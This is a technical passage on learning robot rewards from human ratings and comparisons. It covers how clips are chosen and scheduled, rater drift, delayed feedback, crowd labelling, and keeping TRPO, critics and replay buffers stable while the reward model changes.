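The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training from human feedback in production as an ongoing process in which the preference data and the reward model both keep changing. The supply of human judgements often limits this process, and some recent work tries to update the reward model without them.

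In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model produce several responses to each prompt. A reward model scores the responses and estimates the average score for that prompt. A filter removes the close cases, and the remaining responses become positive examples if they score above the estimate and negative examples if they score below it. The reward model trains on these examples, then scores the same responses again before the language model learns from them. This training raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

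The gain is modest, and the method has a weakness when applied to the hopper. The new labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if the similarity network confidently gives a 5 to a clip that deserves a 1, training on that prediction would reinforce the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues had also tried training their reward model on unlabelled Atari frames, using a different method, and got little improvement and less stable training. A hopper pipeline could train on its own predictions between ratings, but it would still need a person to correct its confident errors.

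## Choosing clips and collecting ratings while the policy changes

After training starts in the hopper pipeline, a person provides only about 150 more ratings, while the policy produces far more behaviour than anyone could watch. The choice of clips therefore determines where the similarity network will be accurate.

### What a rater can judge in 0.3 seconds

The main demonstration lasts 8 seconds, or about 27 segments the length of a 0.3-second clip. If the 150 ratings are spread evenly over the video, each segment gets five or six. That isn't many, since a good match looks different during take-off, rotation and landing.

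For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips, five times as long. They found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in short clips, whereas for longer ones the judging time grew roughly in line with the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way. A 0.3-second clip may well be too short for that, although the demonstration beside it gives the rater some context. But its rating applies to about nine frames instead of 45, so it shows more precisely where the match was good or bad.

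A short clip also may not show the consequences of a movement. If the hopper leaves the ground with the right rotation but too little height to finish the flip, the take-off clip may deserve a 4, and only a later clip shows the crash. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, and the same instruction makes sense here. Reinforcement learning already connects the take-off with the low rewards that follow, so a rater who marks down the take-off because a crash looks likely counts the crash twice.

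One limitation of the interface, according to Gandhi and colleagues, is that the user can't pick out the part of the demonstration where the robot goes wrong. A rater who notices that every landing fails can't ask to see more landings. They propose adding this feature, but in the pipeline they built, the program chooses which parts to show.

### Uniform choice and choice by disagreement

The simplest rule is to pick clips uniformly at random. Gandhi and colleagues did this for the 400 clips in their accuracy test, and they describe no other rule for the clips they collected during training. Each kind of behaviour then gets ratings in proportion to the time the robot spends on it. If the hopper falls after three seconds and lies on the floor for the other five, about 94 of 150 clips will show it on the floor.

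A more ambitious rule looks for clips on which the reward model is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues used their three reward models for this and drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. Each model predicted which clip a person would prefer, and the program sent the raters the pairs with the highest variance between predictions. For ratings, the equivalent is to compare the expected ratings s_1, s_2 and s_3 from three similarity networks:

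$$u = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(s_k-\bar s)^2$$

Here s̄ is the average of the three predictions. If the networks predict 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one clip, u is about 0.007. If they predict 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for another, u is 1.5, so the program shows the second clip to the rater.

In practice, this has not always helped. Some tasks improved when Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing clips uniformly at random in their Atari games, and they went back to random choice.

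There are several possible reasons. Three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. They may also disagree because the clip is hard for people to judge, in which case one more rating helps little. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose clips by the expected value of the information, meaning how much a rating is likely to improve the result. A network can be very uncertain about a strange pose that the robot will never take up again, and rating that pose would do almost nothing to improve the policy.

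### Clips of behaviour the policy has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this last problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They looked at off-policy systems that store past rollouts and choose clips from the whole store. Many of those clips show behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce. Rating such a clip can improve the reward model on average over all possible behaviour without helping the next policy update.

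They first show this with a point that moves across a plane towards a goal. The learner got only eight comparisons in total, each between two five-step clips. Choosing clips uniformly at random or by disagreement often picked ones from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing from the most recent behaviour led to faster learning.

Their full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE, a widely used off-policy system. It picks clips at random from the most recent rollouts (the last ten in most tasks). It draws half of the policy's training data from those same rollouts. And it cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. A program that knew the true reward played the part of the rater. The table gives average final scores, with standard deviations, for some of the tasks:

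| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
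| Opening a door (success, %) | 3,000 | 79.6 ± 39.8 | 84.4 ± 14.5 | 100 |

The gain for the walker is large, but the gain for the door is small compared with the variation between runs, and each task had only five runs. These figures also reflect all three changes together. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues added only the choice of recent clips to PEBBLE, and performance on the walker and cheetah tasks still rose considerably. They also trained the cheetah on 100 comparisons from two real people, and QPA again beat PEBBLE.

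A short derivation explains why accuracy on current behaviour matters so much. Let γ be the discount, the factor by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward. The *value* of an action is the discounted total reward that the policy can expect after taking it. Suppose that, averaged over what the current policy does, the learned reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most ε, and the learner's estimate of the value under r̂ is off by at most α. Hu and colleagues then bound the error in the estimated true value:

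$$\|Q_r^\pi-\hat Q_{\hat r}^\pi\|_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

Q is the value and d^π is the distribution of states and actions that the current policy π visits. The first term comes from adding up the reward error at every future step, ε + γε + γ²ε + …. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.1 can become a value error of 10. Errors on behaviour outside d^π don't enter the bound.

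The bound is a weak guide to choosing clips because it describes how well the learner evaluates its present policy, while improvement requires trying actions that this policy rarely takes. Hu and colleagues set aside some ratings for a wider search by taking 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store, and performance fell. Old clips are a poor place to look for better behaviour because the policy has usually changed for good reason since they were recorded. New behaviour comes from the policy's own exploration, and it enters the pool of recent clips as soon as it happens.

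The pool can also be too small, because two clips from a handful of rollouts may look almost the same, and comparing them then provides little information. But when the pool held the last 50 rollouts instead of the last ten, the advantage disappeared on the four-legged running task.

Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods don't have this problem, because they take their clips from current rollouts. The hopper pipeline uses TRPO, so its clips should be recent when chosen, unless the builder samples from an archive. Hu and colleagues also offer misalignment as the reason clever selection rules so often fail to beat random choice, and they cite the Atari result. Misalignment can explain that result only to a limited extent, because Ibarz and colleagues took their clips from the latest 100,000 steps, so the clips were already recent.

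For the hopper, it is reasonable to choose clips from the newest batch of rollouts and spread them over the 8 seconds of video, so that clips of a robot lying on the floor don't use up the ratings. Choosing clips by disagreement could wait until there is a measured result from uniform choice to compare it with. No experiment has tested this combination on video imitation.

### Spreading 150 ratings over a run

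The program also has to decide when to ask. In their simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked often at first and then less and less, with a rate after T steps proportional to:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

After 2 million steps the rate is half of what it was at the start, and after 8 million it is a fifth. Adding up the rate from the start gives the number of ratings by step T. For N ratings in a run of L steps, with c = 2,000,000:

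$$N(T)=N\,\frac{\ln(1+T/c)}{\ln(1+L/c)}$$

Gandhi and colleagues don't report a schedule or the length of their runs, so take 150 ratings and an illustrative run of 8 million steps:

| Environment step | Ratings so far | Steps between ratings at this point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 21,000 |
| 2 million | 65 | 43,000 |
| 4 million | 102 | 64,000 |
| 6 million | 129 | 86,000 |
| 8 million | 150 | 107,000 |

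An even schedule would have one query every 53,000 steps and yield 75 ratings in each half of the run. The decaying schedule yields 102 in the first half and 48 in the second.

Early ratings affect more of the run. A rating that arrives at step 500,000 can influence the reward for the next 7.5 million steps, and it can stop the policy from settling into bad behaviour. But nearly all the clips at that stage are poor. Late ratings affect less of the run, but they cover the nearly finished backflips and let the rater mark down any new behaviour that the network scores too highly. Hu and colleagues found that on some of the harder tasks, the policy improved quickly at first and then stagnated after the last comparison.

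This schedule may be too steep, because the opening stage has already used 200 of the 350 ratings on random behaviour. The schedule would bring the total to 302 ratings, or 86%, by the time the run is half over. A gentler decay seems better for the hopper. With c = 8 million, the second half of the run gets 62 of the remaining 150 ratings instead of 48.

### What waiting does to a rating

A clip chosen at the right moment can still be rated late if other clips are waiting ahead of it. At the Atari rate of one judgement every 4.8 seconds, a new clip behind 60 others waits 288 seconds if the rater takes the oldest first. If the simulator runs at an assumed 2,000 steps a second, the policy trains for another 576,000 steps in that time. With five clips ahead, the delay is 24 seconds, or 48,000 steps.

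If the policy updates every 5,000 steps, the clip at the end of the long queue is about 115 updates old, and the one at the end of the short queue about ten. The speed of the simulator affects a clip's age as much as the length of the queue does. On a physical robot that takes ten steps a second, the same 4.8 minutes would cover only 2,880 steps.

The schedule above would not produce a queue of 60 by itself, because even at its busiest it sends the rater one clip every 21,000 steps, or about every 11 seconds, and a rating takes 4.8 seconds. Queues build up when the rater stops. A ten-minute break adds 44 clips to the queue at the start of the run and 12 in the last ten minutes. Limiting the queue or showing the newest clip first keeps the rater from working through a long series of old clips after a break.

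An old rating remains accurate after the policy changes, but it may not cover the policy's new behavior. Suppose that at step 1,000,000 the hopper makes a small backward hop, and the rater gives the clip a 2. By the time the rating arrives, at step 1,576,000, the hopper is flipping all the way over and landing on its head. The small hop still deserves a 2, but that rating contains no information about bad landings, which the network urgently needs. Until someone rates such a landing, the policy keeps training on whatever score the network gives it. Deleting the old rating wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the missing one.

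### Raters who work in bursts

Christiano and colleagues tried to make their contractors' labels follow the decaying rate, but this worked only approximately because the contractors worked at uneven speeds. They attribute the irregular progress of their hopper run to a single contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. They did only one run with human labels on that task, so this explanation can't be checked against another.

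A rater who did all 150 ratings in one sitting would finish in 12 minutes. At 2,000 steps a second, the policy would have completed 1.44 million of its 8 million steps by then, and the remaining 82% of the run would have no ratings. In the Atari experiments, human labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: contractors made mistakes, contractors who labelled the same run disagreed, and labelling at an uneven rate concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

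A program can guard against bursts by tying the number of clips it offers to the number of environment steps. Once the rater has rated all the clips allowed for the current stretch of training, the program offers no more until the policy has trained further. This wastes some of the rater's time, so a builder who pays by the hour may prefer to slow or pause the simulator.

### When the meaning of a 3 changes

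Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can also drift as the policy improves, a problem that comparisons mostly avoid. After an hour of watching a robot fall over, a rater may give the first clean jump a 3, then give similar jumps a 2 once they are common. The network is then trained on two different ratings for nearly the same behaviour, and its expected rating ends up somewhere between them.

A shifting rating standard can harm the policy more than a little noise would. If the rater's standard rises as fast as the robot improves, every new version of the backflip gets the same 3 as the version before. The reward network then learns to score the versions equally, so the reward stays flat and gives the policy no signal to keep improving. If the standard loosens instead, a mediocre flip gets full marks.

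The demonstration clip on the screen may reduce this drift but can't remove it, because the rater still decides how much difference from the demonstration warrants a 3 rather than a 4.

Experiments with comparisons show that raters sometimes reward progress rather than results. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano's raters tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars. This helped, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Ibarz's experiments, raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the agent got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues connect this with the argument in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) that people are bad at shaping rewards. A rater who gives the hopper a generous 4 for effort might likewise help it learn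 or get it stuck.

Repeating clips lets the builder measure drift in the rater's standard. If one clip in ten is one the rater has already judged, 150 ratings include 15 repeats and take 72 seconds longer than rating the 135 new clips alone. If the differences between first and second ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to reveal a shift of half a point. Clips that first got a 4 or a 5 are the best ones to repeat, because equal class sampling uses those ratings most often. If the standard has shifted, the builder can ask the rater to judge the most important old clips again.

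### How ratings compare with comparisons

This kind of drift doesn't affect comparisons, because a rater who has become stricter still prefers the better of two clips. But random mistakes affect both kinds of judgement. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that their human raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. These errors made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

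Christiano's claim that people compare clips more consistently than they score them is based on the researchers' experience, not a reported measurement. On simulated robots, comparisons worked clearly better than scores, but a program supplied exact scores in that test. The result therefore shows which kind of label is easier to learn from, not which kind people give more reliably. On Atari, where the program reduced rewards to little more than their sign, the two kinds of label often performed differently on a given game, but neither was better overall.

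Gandhi and colleagues tested this directly with human judgements. With 350 ratings, their agent did two backflips in 8 seconds and earned 3,365 on a hand-written backflip reward. With 350 comparisons, an agent trained by Christiano's method did one backflip and earned 2,064. This favours the rating system as a whole. But its raters also had a demonstration video, whereas the people comparing clips were looking for as many backflips as possible, so the difference could come from the video as easily as from the rating scale.

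The amount of information in a rating depends on the clips. If five ratings are equally common, each carries log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, while a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. If most clips are terrible, so that 80% get a 1 and the other ratings get 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, a rating carries only about 1.1 bits on average. Ratings therefore keep most of their advantage over comparisons only when the chosen clips vary widely in quality.

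A comparison also doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues note that two clips with rewards of 10 and 11 get the same label as two with rewards of 10 and 100. Ratings can distinguish a slight improvement from a large one until the clips reach the maximum rating of 5.

### Feedback while the robot moves

People can also judge an agent's behaviour live instead of rating stored clips, as in TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008. According to Gandhi and colleagues, a human trainer signals whether the agent's current action is good or bad, and the agent learns from the signal.

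By the time the trainer reacts, that action is over. If the hopper moves at 30 steps a second and the trainer takes 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to respond, the action that prompted the signal happened 9 to 27 steps earlier. In a backflip, this interval can include the end of the take-off and much of the rotation, so a complaint about a weak push from the ground may count against a good tuck. Working out which action prompted the feedback is a *credit assignment* problem.

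One remedy is to assign a probability to each possible delay and divide the feedback among recent actions in proportion. This is right on average if the assumed delays are right, but it spreads each signal over many actions. A rating of a stored clip is also ambiguous because it covers nine frames, but those frames are known exactly and don't depend on the rater's reaction time.

Live feedback arrives within about a second, before the policy has changed much, but the robot can't run faster than a person can watch. At 30 steps a second, 8 million steps take 74 hours, compared with 67 minutes at 2,000 steps a second. Christiano and colleagues made a similar objection to two earlier live systems, in which the agent learned only during episodes with feedback from a trainer. They considered this infeasible for Atari games, which can require thousands of hours of play.

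### Asynchronous feedback from a crowd

Physical robots are slow enough for remote raters to keep up with them. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, left a wheeled robot in a living room to learn to drive from one place to another around obstacles. Their system, GEAR, sent the robot's experience to a web page, where people without special training answered questions whenever they had time. Over 8 hours, 40 people gave 453 answers, about one every 64 seconds. For a second task, pushing a bowl with a robot arm, 22 people gave 200 answers in an hour. Both robots learned their tasks, though each started with about ten demonstrations that a person had given by remote control.

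For each question, a person chose which of two states was closer to the goal. A network trained on these answers estimated distance to the goal, and the robot used the estimate to choose the next state to explore from. A second model, trained without human input, estimated which states the current policy could reach.

This division handles delay well. Whether a spot is nearer to the kitchen door doesn't depend on the policy, so an answer is still useful if it arrives an hour late. The robot's ability to reach that spot changes as it learns, but the program can update that part continuously without asking anyone.

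GEAR also tolerates wrong answers better than the hopper pipeline probably would. Its distance network chooses intermediate goals but doesn't supply the reward. The policy learns by treating whatever state it reached as the goal, so it learns how to reach that state even if the original goal was badly chosen. In the hopper pipeline, the similarity network's errors go straight into the reward that the policy maximises. GEAR's success with slow feedback is therefore only weak evidence that the hopper pipeline would work as well under the same conditions.

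Crowds also make ratings harder to use. The 40 people in the living-room experiment gave about 11 answers each. If each had rated clips from 1 to 5, the pipeline would have had 40 personal scales and too few ratings to calibrate any of them. Balsells and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for comparisons. A hopper pipeline with many raters could also use comparisons, or have everyone begin with the same few clips to calibrate their scales.

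Later crowd work has collected a different kind of label asynchronously. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) records a physical robot's states and sends them to people who suggest other actions that would also have worked. The 47 participants, most of whom had never used a robot arm, typically needed 7 to 12 seconds per suggestion. Policies trained on ten actions per state succeeded 74.2% of the time on average, compared with 38.7% with only the recorded action.

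This method has no reward model, and its policy doesn't change while people work, so the labels can't go out of date the way hopper ratings do. A related problem is that people suggest actions the robot never carried out, so the data don't show what states those actions would have led to. A policy that follows the suggestions can reach states it wasn't trained on. To limit this, Song and colleagues give suggested actions less weight than recorded ones, and a researcher checks every suggestion. Between 51% and 98% passed, depending on the task. At 51%, each usable label takes about two suggestions, both of which have to wait for a person to check them.

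## Optimising the policy against a changing reward

Each time the similarity network learns from new ratings, the policy may get a different reward for the same behaviour. The change also affects what reinforcement learning has already learned, because much of that consists of predictions of the old rewards.

### What a new network does to the value estimates

A second network, the *critic*, usually learns alongside the policy. It takes a state s and estimates its value V(s), the discounted total reward that the policy can expect from there. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the critic expected. In its simplest form, with r for the reward and s′ for the next state, the estimate is:

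$$\hat A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If the advantage is positive, the policy update makes the action more likely.

Suppose the discount γ is 0.99 and the old similarity network gives every step a reward of 2. The value of every state is then 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. If a new network gives every step a reward of 1, the correct value falls to 100, but the critic still returns 200. The advantage of every step is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 200 − 200 = −1, so every action looks worse than expected, although none has become worse relative to another.

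A shift as uniform as this does limited harm. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) notes that adding a constant to all the action values leaves the gradient unchanged. The same is true of an error that depends only on the current state. It pushes down the probability of every action available there, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the pushes cancel on average. In a small batch they don't cancel exactly, so the stale critic adds noise by making the policy slightly less likely to repeat whatever it happened to try.

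A worse error arises when the new network changes its score for some behaviour and not for the rest. If the critic was accurate for the old reward, then on average the estimate is:

$$\hat A = A_{\text{old}}(s,a) + r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

A_old is the action's advantage under the old reward. The estimate includes the change in this step's reward but no change in later rewards. For example, if the old network scored landing on the head at 4 and new ratings have lowered that to 1, the landing's reward drops immediately. The take-off that led to it is still credited with a landing worth 4 until the critic has learned the new reward. This error depends on the action, so it doesn't cancel.

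If a new reward network arrives in the middle of a batch, it can make early actions look better than late ones. For example, in a batch of 5,000 steps, the old network might give a reward of 2 to each of the first 2,500 steps and the new one a reward of 1 to each of the rest. Scoring the whole batch again with the new network removes the difference caused by the switch and takes only 5,000 evaluations.

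### How the estimates recover

Many implementations normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If two equally common actions have true advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, the stale critic from the example makes them −0.5 and −1.5. Their average is −1 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so they normalise to 1 and −1, as they would with a correct critic.

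This corrects the uniform shift immediately, but the take-off still gets too much credit. Only the critic can correct that, by moving V(s) towards a target computed from the new rewards. The critic learns very slowly with the target r + γV(s′). In the example, the first target is 1 + 198 = 199, so a full pass over the states reduces the error from 100 to 99, and after 69 passes the critic is still off by 50.

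Targets that include more steps of actual reward reduce the critic's error much faster. Christiano and colleagues ran TRPO with λ = 0.97, which blends targets that use one, two, three or more steps of reward before relying on the critic. With γ = 0.99 and long rollouts, this blend removes a quarter of the error in each pass, so ten passes reduce it from 100 to about 5. The take-off also receives part of the correction before the critic has changed at all. If the landing comes 30 steps later, the change in its reward gets a weight of (0.99 × 0.97)³⁰, or 30%, instead of the correct 0.99³⁰, or 74%.

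TRPO can also run without a critic. In the simpler of Schulman's two versions, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action. If the newest reward network has scored the whole rollout, these sums contain nothing from the old reward. They are noisy, however, because each one also includes the effects of every later action. Gandhi and colleagues don't report whether their implementation had a critic. Someone who uses a critic could rescore the batch whenever a new reward network arrives and train the critic on it for about ten passes before the next policy update.

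### One TRPO update

An update starts with rollouts from the current policy, π_old, and an estimated advantage for each action in them. TRPO then looks for a policy π that increases a *surrogate objective*, so called because it stands in for the true return η:

$$L(\pi)=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

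If the new policy would take an action 1.2 times as often as the old one, L multiplies that action's advantage by 1.2. But the states still come from the old policy. A hopper that jumps differently will soon be in different states, and L doesn't account for this, so it is accurate only for policies close to the old one.

Schulman and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. They prove that:

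$$\eta(\pi)\ge L(\pi)-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi)$$

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage, and D^max is the largest divergence in any state. Maximising the right-hand side at every update would guarantee that the return never falls, but the policy would hardly change. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the fraction is 39,600, so a divergence of just 0.01 lowers the right-hand side by 396, nearly twice the value of a state in the example above.

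TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises L as long as the average divergence stays below δ, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.01 in their robot experiments. If g is the gradient of L, and the matrix F describes how fast the divergence grows as the policy's parameters θ change, the step is approximately:

$$\Delta\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

The program computes F⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, without inverting F. A line search then shortens the step if the real divergence is too large or L hasn't improved.

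Suppose the hopper's policy draws each torque from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving the average of one torque by d produces a divergence of d²/(2σ²), so a limit of 0.01 means one update can move that average by at most 0.14σ.

### Whether the trust region helps with a changing reward

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that was robust to changes in the reward, so they chose policy gradient methods, the family that includes TRPO. These had already worked in a kind of imitation learning where the reward also changes during training. Gandhi and colleagues chose TRPO because, they write, it works well when the reward isn't stationary. They cite Schulman's paper for this, but the rewards in its experiments were fixed. Neither Christiano nor Gandhi compared TRPO with another algorithm under a changing reward, so the claim is based more on how TRPO works than on any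 test.

TRPO doesn't keep its rollouts, so scores from an old reward network can't reappear in a later batch. Any on-policy method has this advantage, with or without a trust region.

The trust region keeps the step size independent of the reward's scale. If the new network's rewards vary ten times as much as the old network's, g becomes ten times larger, but the step in the formula above stays the same. A method with a fixed penalty on divergence would take a step ten times as long. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with one such method, the natural policy gradient, on simulated robots. Over five runs each, policies trained with TRPO learned to hop and to walk, while those trained with the natural gradient learned no gait that moved either robot forward. These experiments used fixed rewards, but a stable step size should matter even more when each new network may spread its scores differently.

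However, if the similarity network gives nearly the same score to everything, the reward contains hardly any information and the gradient is mostly noise. TRPO still scales that gradient up to a full-sized step. The line search offers little protection because it checks the improvement on the same noisy batch.

Many small updates can also add up to a large change in the policy. In the illustrative schedule above, ratings near the end of the run came 107,000 environment steps apart, which is 21 policy updates. If each update moves the average torque by 0.14σ in the same direction, the total shift is about 3σ, to values that the earlier policy almost never chose. If the similarity network scores some movement incorrectly, the policy can change this much before a person rates the result.

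The theory doesn't protect against a wrong reward either, because η is the return under whatever reward the algorithm receives. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.1 can produce a value error of 10, as in the bound from the previous section. If the values of the old and new policies are both wrong by that much, a predicted gain of 15 could be a real loss of 5. Schulman's proof also assumes exact advantages, but a stale critic's estimates are inexact. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a limit, depending on δ, on how much performance a trust-region step can lose, but it also measures performance by the reward the algorithm receives.

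### Keeping the policy flexible

Christiano and colleagues took most of their reinforcement learning settings from work with ordinary rewards. They adjusted only TRPO's *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping the actions random, because TRPO relies on the trust region to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes. They set the bonus to 0.01 for all the robot tasks except the swimmer, which got 0.001.

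As a policy improves on a fixed reward, it usually settles on the actions that work, and σ shrinks. If the next similarity network gives more reward to a different movement, the policy seldom samples it. The policy also shifts towards it more slowly, because the trust region measures distance in units of σ. One update can move the average torque by at most 0.07 when σ = 0.5, but by only 0.007 when σ = 0.05.

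The entropy bonus is small enough that the policy can still concentrate on one movement when it is clearly better. Halving σ for all three of the hopper's torques reduces the entropy by 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, which lowers the bonus by about 0.02 per step at a coefficient of 0.01. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a difference this small affects the choice only where the alternatives are almost equally good.

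### Keeping the reward on one scale

The balance between the reward and the entropy bonus depends on the scale of the rewards. If the similarity network's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the same bonus has five times as much weight relative to them. So a pipeline with an entropy bonus needs to control the reward scale, even though TRPO's step doesn't depend on it.

Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Using 0.05 let them keep the learning rate and entropy bonus that suited the games' real scores. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they chose by experiment, and repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps. They describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

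Ratings from 1 to 5 have a set scale, unlike comparisons, but successive networks may still differ in their average and spread. In the worked example, subtracting each network's own average would turn both the constant 2 and the constant 1 into 0, and the critic would need no correction. More generally, if the new reward is a·r + b, the new value in a long rollout is:

$$V_{\text{new}}=aV_{\text{old}}+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

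The program can use this to correct the critic at once when only the normalisation has changed. In the example, a is 1 and b is −1, so 200 becomes 100.

The reward also depends on which data the average is computed from. Ibarz and colleagues used the labelled clips. With the latest rollouts instead, the reward for the same jump would fall as the robot improved. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a jump with a predicted rating of 3 gets +2 when recent steps average 2, but −1 when they average 3.5. The critic would then have to adjust to a change that no rating caused. For the hopper, it seems better to compute the average and standard deviation once per network version on a fixed set of varied clips.

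Subtracting the average reward is harmless only if every episode has the same length. In the standard hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls. If rewards range from 1 to 5, staying upright longer always earns more. Once the average is shifted to zero, some rewards are negative, and a robot receiving them can do better by falling over and ending the episode. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty because the endings reveal something about the task even to an agent that can't see the reward. An imitation pipeline can run every episode for the full length of the video.

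Gandhi and colleagues don't report using an entropy bonus or reward normalisation. Christiano's tests of individual components didn't include either, so there is no measurement of how much they help when the reward changes.

### Old rewards in a replay buffer

Off-policy methods keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Each stored step, or *transition*, usually contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The actions came from an older policy, which causes its own problems, and the stored reward may also come from an older similarity network.

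Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps, and a new network was installed 200,000 steps ago. The old network scored landing on the head as 4, and the new one scores it as 1. If such landings are equally common throughout the buffer, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 for them. The last of the old scores leave the buffer after another 800,000 steps.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved the problem of outdated rewards by relabelling. After every round of comparisons, their program retrains the reward model and recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer with the new model. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons, running each variant ten times. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and a period of free exploration before the first comparisons improved it further.

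Ibarz and colleagues store the observations, the action and the discount in their buffer, but not the reward. The current reward model computes the reward when the learner draws the transition.

The table compares the computation required with a buffer of a million transitions, one critic update per environment step using 256 transitions, and a new similarity network every 500,000 steps. These numbers are illustrative.

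| Method | Extra evaluations per new network | Remaining error |
|---|---:|---|
| Keep the old reward | 0 | Old scores affect learning until they leave the buffer |
| Relabel the whole buffer | 1 million | The critic is out of date at first, and the learner sees mixed rewards if it continues during relabelling |
| Compute the reward on drawing | 128 million | The critic is out of date at first, and so are any sampling priorities |

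Relabelling takes less computation here because new reward networks are rare and the learner draws each transition many times. If a new network arrived more often than about every 3,900 updates, it would take less computation to calculate each reward when the learner draws the transition. A program can also store each reward with the version of the network that produced it, and recompute the reward when the transition is drawn only if that version is old. This takes at most one evaluation per transition for each version, and the learner never uses an old reward.

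The priorities in the last row come from Ibarz's system, which draws a transition more often if the critic's prediction for it was badly wrong. The program computes this error when it adds a transition and updates it only when it draws that transition again. If the reward for a landing drops from 4 to 1 while its priority is low, the learner may not draw it for a long time, even though the critic's error is now large. When a new reward network arrives, resetting the priorities or drawing part of each batch uniformly would help.

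Even with correct rewards, the critic takes time to adjust. Lee and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method whose critic learns from targets computed by a delayed copy of itself. After relabelling, this copy still contains value estimates learned from the old reward. In the hopper pipeline, the buffer must also store the frame number because the reward depends on it.

PEBBLE is good evidence that a changing reward doesn't rule out off-policy learning. Given 1,400 simulated comparisons, it matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Christiano's method with PPO, a successor to TRPO, and it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. They taught the hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons they made themselves, compared with 900 in Christiano's work and 350 ratings in Gandhi's. But they give no score for this backflip,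 and the robot didn't have to follow a video. PEBBLE collects comparisons in sessions and relabels stored experience before learning continues, so it didn't test relabelling in a fully asynchronous pipeline.

### Letting the reward change slowly

If the reward changes slowly enough, the critic and the policy can keep up with it. Suppose each update removes a quarter of the critic's error, as in the example with λ = 0.97, and changes in the reward move the correct value by 2 between updates. The error then settles at 2/0.25 = 8. If the correct value moves by 20 between updates, the error settles at 80.

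*Two-timescale* methods turn this into a rule for the learning rates. At update k, the fast learner has rate α_k and the slow learner has rate β_k, with β_k/α_k approaching zero as k grows. With α_k = k^−0.6 and β_k = k^−0.9, the ratio is 0.13 after a thousand updates and 0.016 after a million. The slow learner is then almost fixed while the fast one learns, so the fast one has almost converged by the time the slow one changes much. In the hopper pipeline, the critic should learn fastest, then the policy, then the similarity network.

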